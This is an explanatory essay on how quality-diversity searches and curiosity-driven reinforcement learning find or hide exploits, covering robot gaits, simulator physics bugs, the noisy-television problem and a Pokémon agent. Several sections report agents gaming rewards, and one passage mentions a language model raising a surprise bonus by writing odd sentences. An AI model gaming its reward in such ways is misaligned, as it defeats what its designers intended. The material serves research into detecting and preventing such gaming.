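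A made-up set cover problem shows how cells can help. Five small sets each cover a different one of five elements and cost 1, while one big set covers all five and costs 10. The score rewards coverage first and low cost second. A search that keeps only its top scorer will soon find the big set and then get stuck, because adding a small set raises the cost and removing the big set leaves every element uncovered. The five small sets together cost only 5, but to reach them the search has to add all five and remove the big set in a single step.

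If MAP-Elites has one cell for each number of covered elements, it keeps the empty collection in the cell for zero and can add small sets to it one at a time. Each partial collection has the lowest cost in its cell, so it survives even though the big set scores much higher. Adding the fifth small set completes a cover with a cost of 5, which replaces the big set. The partial collections serve as stepping stones, and Qian and colleagues explain their result the same way.

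*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) also proves results about a simple version of MAP-Elites, on strings of bits and on combinatorial problems. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) does the same for finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network, a task that requires many different solutions at once.

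All these proofs treat a higher score as a better solution. In the set cover example, the big set could be an easy exploit and the five small sets the intended solution, or the other way round. MAP-Elites reaches the small sets in both cases.

### Visiting exploits without a reward

A similar relabeling works for the hard maze. Suppose the designer wanted the robots to go somewhere else, and the small circle around the goal gave a top score only because of an error in the scoring code. Every robot would get the same score as before, so both searches would run as they did. Selection by score would have found the exploit in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search in 39.

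Novelty search gave no reward for approaching that circle, and it would not have filled the population with robots that stopped there. Ignoring the score removes the reward for an exploit, but a search meant to cover all behaviors is still likely to find it.

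## How the description of behaviour reveals or hides exploits

A behaviour characterization gives many different candidates the same short list of numbers, so MAP-Elites and novelty search can't tell those candidates apart. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* that this description typically covers how a candidate solves the problem, while the score covers how well. An exploit gets its score in a way the designer didn't intend, so the description might expose it where the score can't, depending on what the designer chose to measure.

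### Hidden, separated and spreading exploits

In MAP-Elites, as in the grid of walking robots, an exploit replaces a legitimate solution that has the same description and a lower score. The designer later sees a good score in an ordinary-looking cell, with no sign that a legitimate solution was ever there.

In novelty search, the order of discovery matters rather than the score. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) point out in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* that once the search has found a candidate with some behaviour, others with the same behaviour no longer count as novel and are less likely to become parents. A legitimate solution found after an exploit with the same behaviour description will therefore probably have few descendants.

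If an exploit and an intended solution have different behaviour descriptions, MAP-Elites keeps both, and the designer can replay them side by side. Some exploits are then obvious. One six-legged robot, for example, walked on its elbows and so filled the cell meant for robots whose feet never touch the ground. But the archive doesn't mark which candidate is the exploit, so somebody still has to watch the replays.

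Many loopholes work under more than one description, but a better description can keep more honest solutions in the archive even if it doesn't remove any exploits. If exploits always score higher and the search runs for long enough, they fill every cell they can reach, and honest solutions keep only the cells that exploits can't reach. Suppose honest solutions can reach 60 cells, exploits can reach 45, and 30 of these cells are reachable by both. The final archive then contains 45 exploits and 30 honest solutions. If a different description cuts the overlap to 5 cells and leaves the other totals unchanged, the archive still contains 45 exploits but has 55 honest solutions.

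### One robot under three descriptions

In a made-up example, a two-legged robot is scored by how far it travels straight ahead in ten seconds. The designer wants it to walk upright. The search also finds a robot that uses a friction bug to slide on both feet without stepping, one that tumbles head over heels, and one that lies on its belly and pushes itself along with alternate feet.

| Movement | Distance | Time each foot touches the ground | Average height of the torso | Average tilt from upright |
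|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 4.2 m | 50% | 0.9 m | 5° |
| Sliding | 4.8 m | 100% | 0.9 m | 5° |
| Tumbling | 4.6 m | 10% | 0.5 m | 90° |
| Crawling | 4.4 m | 50% | 0.15 m | 85° |

The designer could describe these robots by final position, foot contact, or body height and tilt. Suppose MAP-Elites uses cells one metre wide for position and divides each of the other measurements into five equal steps.

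| Characterization | Separates walking from | Gives walking the same cell as | Robots left in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | Nothing | Sliding, tumbling, crawling | Slider |
| Foot contact | Sliding, tumbling | Crawling | Slider, tumbler, crawler |
| Body height and tilt | Tumbling, crawling | Sliding | Slider, tumbler, crawler |

The walker doesn't survive under any of the three descriptions. Final position is the worst choice here because it mostly repeats the score. Robots that travel equally far straight ahead stop in the same place. Final position would put the walker and a slider that covered nine metres in different cells, but a weaker slider that stopped after 4.8 metres would still replace the walker in its cell.

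Foot contact and body height together separate all four movements, so the walker survives, but combining the descriptions makes the archive larger. With five steps per measurement, contact for two feet makes 25 cells, and so do height and tilt, but all four measurements make 625. A search with 100,000 evaluations then has 160 per cell on average instead of 4,000. Many cells would be impossible to fill, which eases the problem somewhat, but the search still has to improve solutions in far more cells with the same number of evaluations.

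Doncieux and Mouret (2013), in *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances*, propose using several descriptions instead of choosing one. Their search either averages the distance between two candidates across the descriptions or switches between descriptions at random, which takes less computation. Averaging would distinguish the walker from every exploit in the example, because each exploit differs from it in at least one measurement. With switching, the crawler and the walker would look identical whenever the search was using foot contact.

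### What experiments on the choice have measured

Researchers have mostly compared characterizations by how quickly a search succeeds or how high it scores. None of the experiments below counted exploits, so any conclusions about gaming drawn from them are inferences.

Kistemaker and Whiteson give the most exact theory of when two candidates should share a description. They consider the probability that a candidate's descendant will have a given fitness after a given number of generations of mutation. If two candidates have the same probabilities for every fitness value and number of generations, exploring both is redundant, and a shared description should speed up the search. If the probabilities are very different, a shared description can make the search overlook the more promising candidate.

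They tested this on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. Each candidate was a point that had to get from one corner to the opposite one, and mutation moved it by up to three squares in each direction. They ran each setting 70 times, with up to two million evaluations per run.

- With the point's position as the description, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average.
- Points that mirror each other across the diagonal from start to goal have equal prospects. When each such pair shared a description, the search needed only 27,427.
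- When points shared a description with their mirror images across the other diagonal, which have different prospects, only 6 of the 70 runs succeeded, although the number of descriptions was the same as in the faster version.

In another test, the candidates had three extra points that didn't affect the score. When the description included all three, 29 of the 70 runs failed.

Under this theory, an exploit and an honest solution should get the same description if they have the same current and future scores, which is troubling for anyone worried about exploits. If the points on one side of the diagonal were exploits and those on the other side were honest, the fastest version, which needed 27,427 evaluations, would hide the difference completely. Dropping measurements that don't affect the score can also hide exploits. For example, the height of a robot's torso may have no effect on a distance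 score but still be the clearest sign that the robot is crawling.

Using larger cells is another way to merge descriptions. Kistemaker and Whiteson merged neighbouring squares into blocks of up to 20 by 20. This never sped up the search, and it slowed it once a block was wider than the largest mutation, because mutations then seldom led to a new description. At least in novelty search, coarse measurements seem to hide differences without saving time.

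Kistemaker and Whiteson also ran novelty search in three mazes, describing each robot's behaviour either by its final position or by its position at eight moments during the trial. Final position worked better in Lehman and Stanley's medium maze, and there was no significant difference in the hard one. In a star-shaped maze, final position was much worse. Many robots got stuck in its narrow corridors, so different routes ended at nearly the same place, and Kistemaker and Whiteson speculate that a robot's whole route may affect the potential of its offspring. Of the three mazes, the star-shaped one is most like the problem of a hidden exploit. If a bug let a robot pass through a wall, its final position might look normal, but a record of its route could reveal the bug.

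Other studies compare descriptions written for one task with generic ones that work for any robot. Mouret and Doncieux (2012), in *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics*, note that scores in this field reward a robot only for achieving its task "and not how to achieve it". Descriptions written for particular tasks often leave out the method too. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, list the ones Mouret and Doncieux used: where the robot stopped in a maze, which of seven light switches it had activated, and where the balls lay after a ball-collecting trial. A robot that carried a ball to its place would get the same description as one that knocked it there through a wall.

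One generic method compares two robots' complete records of sensor and motor values. It would probably tell those two robots apart, but it couldn't reveal an exploit that doesn't show up in those values, such as one that relies on an error in the scoring code. Gomes and colleagues also object that generic descriptions create very large behaviour spaces and that people can hardly read them. This makes exploits harder to find, because a designer has to understand an archive to spot anything suspicious in it.

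Their own method derives the description automatically from the experimenter's list of the objects in the task and their properties. The software computes the size of each group of objects, its average state, how far apart its members are, and the distance between groups. It records the average of each measure over the trial and its final value. They compared this method with hand-written descriptions on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs per method. In one task, robots had to gather before any went through a gate that soon closed. In another they had to share a charging station, and in the third they had to catch fleeing prey. The hand-written descriptions contained four numbers, and the derived ones 21 to 27.

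Every version that combined novelty with the score beat selection by score alone. The hand-written descriptions led to slightly higher scores than the best derived version on two of the three tasks, but Gomes and colleagues saw no clear difference between the best robots. As in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, the long descriptions reduced performance only slightly, which is encouraging for a designer who wants extra measurements to catch exploits. In the charging task, the plain derived version explored a region of behaviour that the other methods largely missed. Gomes and colleagues don't report whether it contained anything like an exploit.

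The best derived version gave more weight to measurements that were statistically related to the score. Each weight was 0.25 plus the mutual information between the measurement and the score, which is zero if the two are unrelated. In the gate task, whether the gate was closing at the end had a mutual information of 2.37 and so a weight of 2.62, about ten times the weight of an unrelated measurement. If an exploit and an honest solution score the same, the measurement that distinguishes them may be unrelated to the score, and its low weight then makes the two look more similar.

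In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), the same three researchers, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, used final position as the description of behaviour in all six mazes and varied the other settings, with 180 runs for each combination. An archive of randomly chosen candidates led to more even exploration than an archive of the most novel ones, whatever the number of neighbours in the novelty formula. This matters for exploits because a description can separate an exploit from an intended solution only if the search reaches both.

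### Learned descriptions

A search can also learn its description of behaviour from data. It records detailed data from each trial, such as every joint angle or a series of images, and trains a model to compress the record into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Those numbers become the description, and the search retrains the model as it collects new behaviour. Antoine Cully's AURORA (2019) is a well-known method of this kind. In *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025), the model also learns how to divide the space of behaviours into cells.

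This works without the designer anticipating a particular exploit, but the compression favours whatever varies most. Suppose a model must compress a record of two unrelated measurements into one number while minimising the squared error of the rebuilt record. It should keep the measurement with the larger variance. If robots veer left or right with a standard deviation of 2 metres, their sideways position has a variance of 4 square metres. If half of them walk with their torsos at 0.9 metres and half crawl at 0.15 metres, height has a variance of only 0.14 square metres. The model will keep sideways position, which the designer doesn't care about, and discard the difference between walking and crawling.

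But if a physics bug throws one robot in 1,000 into the air, giving it an average height of 100 metres, that robot alone raises the variance of height to about 10. The model then keeps height, and the flying robot's description is far from all the others. Learned descriptions should therefore separate extreme, unexpected exploits well but subtle ones poorly. Rescaling the measurements to equal variance would help with the crawler, but it would also give meaningless measurements the same importance as useful ones.

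Retraining can also come too late. If crawlers and walkers share cells at first, the crawlers replace the walkers. A later version of the model may separate the two, but the search has to discover walking again before walkers can fill the new cells.

### Could the designer have repaired the score instead?

A sceptic could argue that a designer who knows that torso height reveals crawling could skip all this and simply disqualify robots with low torsos. Kistemaker and Whiteson give this objection some support, writing that choosing a characterization requires knowing which features affect fitness, and that finding a good one may be as hard as solving the original problem.

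The sceptic is right about loopholes that the designer already knows and can state as a rule. For example, there is no reason to keep a cell open for programs that return an empty list.

But they also note that the designer doesn't need to know how those features affect fitness, whereas writing a new score requires that knowledge. Suppose the designer adds a bonus for height to the distance score. If crawlers can reach 6 metres, the walker that covers 4.2 metres wins only if the bonus is more than 2.4 points per metre of height. At 2.5 points, a robot that stands still at 0.9 metres gets 2.25. A robot that takes its first step, travels half a metre and falls, with an average height of 0.3 metres, gets 1.25. The repaired score is deceptive, because standing still earns more than a first attempt at walking. A strict minimum height avoids this problem, but it may rule out a crouching walk that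 the designer would have liked. Using height in the description requires neither a bonus nor a minimum, and it separates crawling, tumbling and rolling from upright walking, including versions that the designer never thought of.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe engineering optimization as a cycle of running the search, finding the result unacceptable and changing the score. A behaviour description that reveals exploits can help in this cycle by letting the designer see which rule is missing while keeping some solutions that don't use the exploit in the archive. It is most useful when the designer has a rough idea of what might matter but doesn't yet know what will go wrong.

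## Unintended gaits and simulator exploits in robot archives

The robot that walked on its elbows came from one of the first experiments with MAP-Elites, described in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014). The team wanted a walking robot to recover from damage within two minutes. A robot that has lost a leg can't use its normal gait, and learning a new one from scratch takes hours. The team therefore evolved thousands of different gaits in simulation beforehand, so the damaged robot only had to find one that still worked. Because the gaits then had to work on a real robot, the experiment also gives some evidence of how far simulated scores can be trusted.

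### An archive of 13,000 gaits

The robot had six legs and 18 motors. A gait was a list of 36 numbers that set how far, when and for how long the joints of each leg swung. Each number had 21 possible values, so there were about 4 × 10^47 possible gaits. The score was the distance the robot moved in a given direction during five simulated seconds. The behaviour characterization was the share of time that each foot touched the ground, recorded as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gave 5^6, or 15,625, cells.

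MAP-Elites started with 400 random gaits. Whenever it copied a gait, each of the gait's 36 numbers had a 5% chance of changing, or 1.8 changes per copy on average. A full run had 40 million evaluations, or 2,560 per cell, took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, and filled about 13,000 cells.

The team also compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, using eight runs of 20 million evaluations for each.

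| | MAP-Elites | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 12,968 | 8,624 |
| Average speed of the stored gaits | 0.22 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Fastest gait | 0.40 m/s | 0.21 m/s |

Many unusual patterns of foot contact must be easy to reach, because random sampling filled more than half of the grid. Finding a fast gait for each pattern was much harder.

### From the simulator to the damaged robot

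The real robot begins with the gait that was fastest in simulation. It walks for five seconds, measures its speed with a camera, and updates its predictions for the rest of the archive. Its prediction for each gait is

predicted speed = simulated speed + correction

After one trial, each gait's predicted speed changes by roughly the error in the tested gait's prediction, multiplied by the similarity between the two gaits, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a gait reached 0.40 m/s in simulation but 0.30 on the robot. With the team's settings, a gait that differs from it by 25 percentage points in the contact of one foot has a similarity of 0.75, so its prediction falls by 0.075 m/s. If the difference is 100 points, the similarity is only 0.06, and the prediction hardly changes. One trial can thus lower the predictions for many similar gaits whose speeds were too high in simulation. The robot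 stops testing when a gait it has tried reaches 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait in the archive.

The team built eight archives and used each five times per condition, so each row in this table of median speeds covers 40 runs.

| Condition of the real robot | Gait found by trial and error | Standard hand-designed gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
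| One leg without power | 0.22 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.21 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

The undamaged robot typically needed three trials. With a shortened, unpowered or missing leg, it needed about eight, which took roughly a minute.

Cully and colleagues don't give simulated and real speeds for the same gait, but their other figures suggest that the real robot was about 20% slower. The fastest simulated gait reached about 0.40 m/s, while the undamaged robot settled on gaits with a median of 0.32 m/s. With one leg removed, the median was 0.26 m/s in simulation and 0.21 m/s on the real robot. The comparison is rough, partly because the simulated tests removed each leg in turn. Camera error explains little of the difference, since the median reading was only 2.2% too low.

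The search on the undamaged robot would have stopped after one trial if the fastest simulated gait had reached 90% of its predicted speed. At least about 95% of the runs continued to a second trial, so the fastest simulated gait nearly always fell short of its prediction by more than 10%. This is partly to be expected when selecting the fastest of 13,000 candidates, because gaits whose speed the simulator overestimates are more likely to rank first.

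A shortfall of this size doesn't make a gait an exploit, because a robot that reaches 0.32 m/s instead of the expected 0.40 m/s is still walking, and faster than with the hand-designed gait. A simulator exploit would get most of its speed from a physics error and barely move the real robot. The study doesn't report how many gaits were exploits, and each run tried only a few of the 13,000 gaits.

The measurements on the real robot also had a loophole. When damage made the robot flip over, the camera software could report that it had moved several metres forwards or backwards. The fastest simulated gait covers two metres in five seconds, so one false reading could have made falling over look like the best gait in the archive. To prevent this, the team counted every reading below zero or above two metres as zero.

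Running the whole search on hardware also avoids simulator exploits. Mouret and Clune did this in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) with a soft robot arm that was hard to simulate, using 640 evaluations in each run of MAP-Elites. The same approach would be impractical for the six-legged robot. Each trial takes about eight seconds, so 40 million trials would take ten years, even if the robot never wore out.

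### Was the elbow gait an exploit?

One of the 15,625 cells was for gaits in which no foot touches the ground. The team thought it would be impossible to fill, but MAP-Elites filled it. Video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The software ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial, so the robot's starting position didn't count as foot contact.

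The first of the two large anecdote collections lists this gait as an unexpected but valid solution, while its sequel, by Dharna and colleagues, lists it as an exploit. Jeff Clune co-authored both collections and the robot study.

I think the first classification is closer. The robot did move forward, and neither account mentions a physics error. The archive was also meant to collect ways of walking that might still work after damage, and a robot with six broken feet could use this gait.

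The gait reveals a flaw in the behaviour characterization. Foot contact was a stand-in for how much each leg takes part in walking, and by that measure the elbow walker uses no legs at all. This could lead the damaged robot to try a gait that fails. After the robot lost a leg, many of the gaits that still worked had little or no contact for that foot. The elbow walker has the lowest possible contact for every foot, but it may need all its legs. Trying it would do little harm, since one failed trial takes eight seconds and lowers the gait's predicted performance.

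A search for speed alone would have discarded the elbow walker unless it was the fastest gait. MAP-Elites kept it because the grid had a cell for it. The broader search did produce a stranger result in this case, but the designers had in effect asked for one by including that cell.

MAP-Elites also got around a restriction on a robot arm. Researchers were using it to collect ways of moving a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the search found a fast sweeping movement that forced the fingers open against the box, and the arm could then carry it. This met the stated goal of moving the box, so it would count as an exploit only if the goal was to find out what the arm could do without grasping.

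### Flawed scores and faulty physics

Peter Krčah's attempts to evolve jumping creatures produced clearer exploits. He first scored each virtual creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that never moved.

He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower would score zero. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before. They consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. At the start of the trial, they kicked the bottom of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the bottom block high into the air.

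These creatures exploited the score without needing a simulator error. A real pole with a heavy top would fall over in much the same way, so building one would not have exposed the problem. Somebody had to watch the creature and notice that it wasn't jumping.

Other creatures did depend on faulty physics. Karl Sims's simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and its errors accumulated when a body part moved fast. Some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts, gained energy from these errors and moved quickly through the water. In later work on soft robots by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells (the small blocks that made up a body). Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out. The repeated pushes added energy that a real robot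 would not have, making the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

An archive that grouped robots by body size could confine the soft-robot exploit to the small robots, because the exploit needs a small body. It probably couldn't confine the twitching in the same way, because creatures of many sizes might be able to do it.

### A humanoid without its reset rule

Dharna and colleagues describe a more recent case involving a simulated humanoid robot. Trials in this task usually end as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without this rule, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, fall, and thrash on the ground for the rest of the trial. The penalties for wasted energy would count against its earlier good steps.

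When Sumeet Batra's team removed the rule, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself forward with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Each foot was off the ground for almost the entire trial, which the researchers had thought impossible.

The algorithm was Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence, or PPGA. Dharna and colleagues describe it as based on novelty search and say that the team rewarded new behaviour instead of success at the task. The original paper describes it differently. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, present a quality-diversity algorithm that uses the score throughout. It combines an archive with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and repeats four steps:

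1. Starting from one neural network, PPO estimates which changes would raise the score and which would increase the contact time of each foot.
2. The algorithm mixes these changes in different proportions to make a batch of new networks.
3. It tests each network in ten parallel simulations and adds it to the archive if it scores well enough for its cell.
4. It moves the starting network in the direction that seems most likely to improve the archive.

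The score rewards forward progress and stability and penalises energy use. The hip-gliding robot therefore could not keep its cell against faster or more efficient competitors just by behaving in a new way.

Dharna and colleagues call the glide an exploit and group it with behaviours that use bugs in a physics engine, but they don't identify a bug. The team wanted to see unusual gaits, and after it removed the height rule, nothing in the task required the robot to stay upright. The glide could still depend on a simulator error, because the hips slide over the ground and contact remains difficult to simulate, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the differences between simulated and real robots. The story doesn't include a test on a real robot or the simulated robot's speed.

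The story also doesn't show that searching for diversity caused the glide. With the height rule in place, PPGA found upright gaits, including a fast jumping gait in which one foot touched the ground 30% of the time and the other 22%. The rule made the hip glide impossible for any algorithm. Once the rule was removed, a search for score alone might also have found the glide, but the story doesn't include such a run.

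### No count of exploits per archive

A limited literature search, part of it restricted to work from 2025 onwards, found no study that compares the number of exploits in an archive with the number found by a score-driven search. Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with ordinary evolution on simulated soft robots, and MAP-Elites found good solutions across a much larger part of the grid. But they measured scores and coverage, and exploits can raise both.

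Batra and colleagues use similar measures, including the best score, coverage (the share of cells filled), and the QD-score (the sum of all scores in the archive). Suppose an archive of 100 cells contains 60 valid gaits that score 5 each. Gaits that exploit a physics error and score 10 each then fill 20 empty cells and replace 10 valid gaits. The best score doubles, coverage rises from 60% to 80%, and the QD-score rises from 300 to 550. All three measures improve, although the number of valid gaits falls from 60 to 50.

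Batra and colleagues also retested every network in their archives 50 times and averaged the results. This corrects scores that were high by luck, but because the repeats used the same simulator, a gait that relied on a consistent physics error would still score well.

The closest comparison on real robots is *Novelty and Objective-based Neuroevolution of a Physical Robot Swarm* (Stonedahl, Stonedahl and colleagues, 2017), which used wheeled robots instead of legged ones and no MAP-Elites archive. The researchers evolved controllers for eight small robots that had eight minutes to find eight targets in a U-shaped arena. They ran novelty search and score-driven search 30 times each in a simulator, with noise based on measurements of the real robots, then tested the best controller from each method in 32 trials on the real robots.

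The real results closely followed the simulated ones, and the score-driven controller did slightly better than the one from novelty search in both settings. Performance was slightly lower on the real robots, perhaps because they sometimes got stuck together or knocked each other over. Neither controller seems to have depended much on errors in the simulator, though two controllers are too few to estimate how often either method produces controllers that depend on such errors.

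Both controllers probably also exploited the arena's fixed shape. Stonedahl and colleagues think it very likely that the evolved controllers did this, for example by preferring left turns. The best score-driven controller used only one of the robot's 12 distance readings. If the goal was to search unfamiliar places, as the rescue scenario behind the task suggests, the fixed shape was a loophole in the test. The real arena had the same shape as the simulated one, so the hardware trials couldn't reveal whether the controllers depended on it.

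## How novelty and curiosity scores are gamed

Novelty search does not use the task's score. It rewards candidates for their distance from earlier behaviours, which is also a proxy. The designer hopes that a large distance means a candidate differs in an interesting or useful way, but a search can increase the distance without producing such differences.

Suppose a designer wants a collection of walking styles and describes each robot by where it stops. A robot can score as novel through trivial variation, by walking exactly like an earlier robot but stopping a metre further on. It can do so through randomness, by bouncing off walls so erratically that it stops somewhere new in every trial. It can also do so through a false description, by falling in a way that makes the camera record the wrong position, as could happen with the damaged six-legged robot. In each case the archive grows without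 gaining a new way of walking.

### Trivial variation

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) applies Goodhart's law to hand-written measures of novelty and diversity, and warns that an agent could exploit them with many solutions that differ only superficially. Its example is an agent that could rearrange silverware indefinitely, because every arrangement is new and the agent can learn to make each one.

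They built this problem into a test in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones that repeated them with larger numbers, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. By a simple count, an agent that mastered only the 90 repeats would have six times as many skills as one that mastered only the 15 interesting tasks.

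Grouping similar behaviours reduces the problem, but somebody has to choose the groups. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that if there are more possible objects than a system could ever encounter, a measure of rarity depends completely on how one groups or smooths them. Counting two pieces of wood and ten pieces as the same result removes trivial variation, but it would hide a real difference in a game where ten pieces are enough to build a bridge.

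### Prediction error and the noisy television

Reinforcement learning has its own version of novelty, called curiosity. The agent carries a model that predicts what it will see next, and it earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

‖f(x, a) − φ(y)‖²

Here x is what the agent sees now, a is its action, and y is what it sees next. The function φ turns y into a shorter summary, and f is the model's prediction of that summary. The prediction error should be large in unfamiliar places and shrink as the model learns, which pushes the agent to move on.

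This fails when the prediction error can't shrink. Suppose a pixel turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25. A screen of 200 such pixels gives a total error of 50 however long the model trains, while the error in a new corridor may start higher but soon falls towards zero. In the long run, an agent gets more reward by watching the screen. This is called the noisy-television problem, and *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes watching the television as reward hacking. The agent is exploiting a loophole, because the reward includes prediction errors the agent can't learn from.

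Burda and colleagues first found that curiosity often works well. They trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. With one choice of φ, the curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games. They suggest this may be because designers lay out games to reward exploration. They saw no sign of the television problem in these games, so they built an environment to demonstrate it.

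In one experiment, an agent started in the room of a nine-room maze furthest from the goal and got a point for reaching it. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel, learning became drastically slower, but some agents still reached the goal consistently after long enough training.

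Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found a similar exploit that they had not deliberately set up. They put agents in randomly generated three-dimensional mazes and gave them a standard set of nine actions, including firing a weapon. Agents rewarded for prediction error learned to keep firing until they ran out of ammunition, because the model predicted the resulting images poorly.

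The curiosity method they tested came from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Its φ is meant to keep only information about things the agent can affect. That should filter out a television that changes by itself, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that it doesn't filter out one the agent can change with a remote control, and the weapon worked in much the same way.

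Savinov and colleagues also measured how much of a maze the agents covered when there was no goal to find. The table gives the number of grid cells visited, averaged over 30 runs.

| Exploration reward | Firing allowed | Firing removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 217 |
| Prediction error | 72 | 87 |
| Reachability | 475 | 492 |
| Direct reward for new grid cells | 796 | 795 |

With the prediction-error reward, agents covered less than half as much of the maze as agents with no reward at all. Taking away the weapon barely helped. Savinov and colleagues suspect that the agents then stayed close to textured walls, where a small movement changes the view most. They had perhaps just switched to the next best source of surprise. The reward still helped in two of the harder mazes with a goal, where it raised the average task reward from 8.6 to 11.2 and from 1.5 to 2.7.

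The same paper proposed the reachability reward, which it gives only for views that the agent couldn't have reached within a few steps from views stored during the same trial. The view just after a shot is one step away from the view before it, so firing gets no reward.

### Flowers and waves in Pokémon

An archive of past behaviour doesn't prevent this kind of exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Peter Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red with a reward like novelty search's. His program stored shrunken copies of screens and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed from all of them by more than a threshold.

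The reward quickly got the agent out of the starting room, but the agent then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked around. Their movements kept producing new combinations. If three characters can each stand on any of 20 squares, for example, the same spot can look 6,840 different ways. The agent could earn reward more easily by watching this movement than by travelling to the next town.

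Whidden raised the novelty threshold, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This probably worked because the animations changed only a small part of the screen. A threshold set too high could also exclude small changes that matter, such as the removal of a tree that blocks a path. Another option is to give the agent a list of the objects on the screen instead of the pixels, so that a flower's movement doesn't count as novel. Dharna and colleagues warn that this may only shift the problem to a higher level, where the agent finds new ways to trigger the reward. Similarly, *BAMDP Shaping* notes that an agent whose reward ignores repeated images would not get stuck on a television with a few channels, but could still get stuck on an endless series of new pictures.

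The same thing could happen in evolutionary search. If a robot's final position depends on chance, its children will probably behave erratically too and keep landing in new places. MAP-Elites could then fill dozens of cells with a single behaviour.

### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

The oldest remedy, from 1991, rewards an agent when its prediction errors shrink. A television then stops producing reward because the agent's model never gets better at predicting it. This requires the agent to estimate how much it is learning, a difficulty already noted in the 2017 curiosity paper.

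Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a recent version called Learning Progress Monitoring. It uses two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the error would have been before the first network's latest update. The reward is

expected log error before the update − log error now

Suppose an update halves the average squared error in a corridor from 0.08 to 0.04. The agent then earns ln 2, or 0.69, for visiting the corridor. The error on the television's random pixels stays at 0.25, so the agent earns about zero for watching them.

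Hou and colleagues tested the method on noisy tasks based on images of handwritten digits, in a three-dimensional maze and on Atari games. They report that its reward settled faster than those of existing methods, and that its agents explored more of the maze and scored higher on Atari. They also prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information the model gains, and is zero when the model gains none. The proof sets no upper limit on the reward, so a high reward could still come with little learning. It also assumes that the noise is normally distributed.

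Even so, they call robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. They write that most earlier methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data before they can filter out noise, so noise dominates early exploration. The tests are also often small. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which rewards cumulative improvement in prediction, uses a 30-by-30 grid. Half of the squares show a fixed image, and the other half show 200 random pixels that change on every visit. This is a useful test, but the noise in a real task isn't as neatly separated from everything else.

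Some researchers have gone back to rewarding surprise when training language models. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) criticise a method that gives a model a larger curiosity bonus the more improbable its own answer was. They argue that curiosity should concern how the environment responds to an agent's actions. A model with such a bonus might raise its reward by writing odd sentences, creating for itself the surprise it is rewarded for.

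Rewarding learning progress also doesn't stop an agent from pursuing trivial variation, because the agent does improve at each new arrangement of silverware. The logarithm in Hou and colleagues' reward may make this worse. Reducing an error from 0.0008 to 0.0004 gives the same reward as reducing it from 0.08 to 0.04, so an agent could keep getting rewarded for perfecting unimportant details.

Forgetting could be another source of false progress. Zhang and colleagues choose training tasks by how much the agent's recent success rate differs from its longer-term average, in either direction, so that the agent also practises skills it is losing. This measure is sensible for choosing tasks, but an agent rewarded for it could earn points by repeatedly forgetting and relearning a skill.

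Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise a more practical objection, which is that a system has to choose what to work on before it can measure how much it will learn. They measure progress by how much a system can shorten its description of the data, and show that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. They found the same trend on three simple kinds of computer. This could help a search give up on noise. But trivial tasks can supply a long run of small improvements, which would keep the predicted chance of another breakthrough high.

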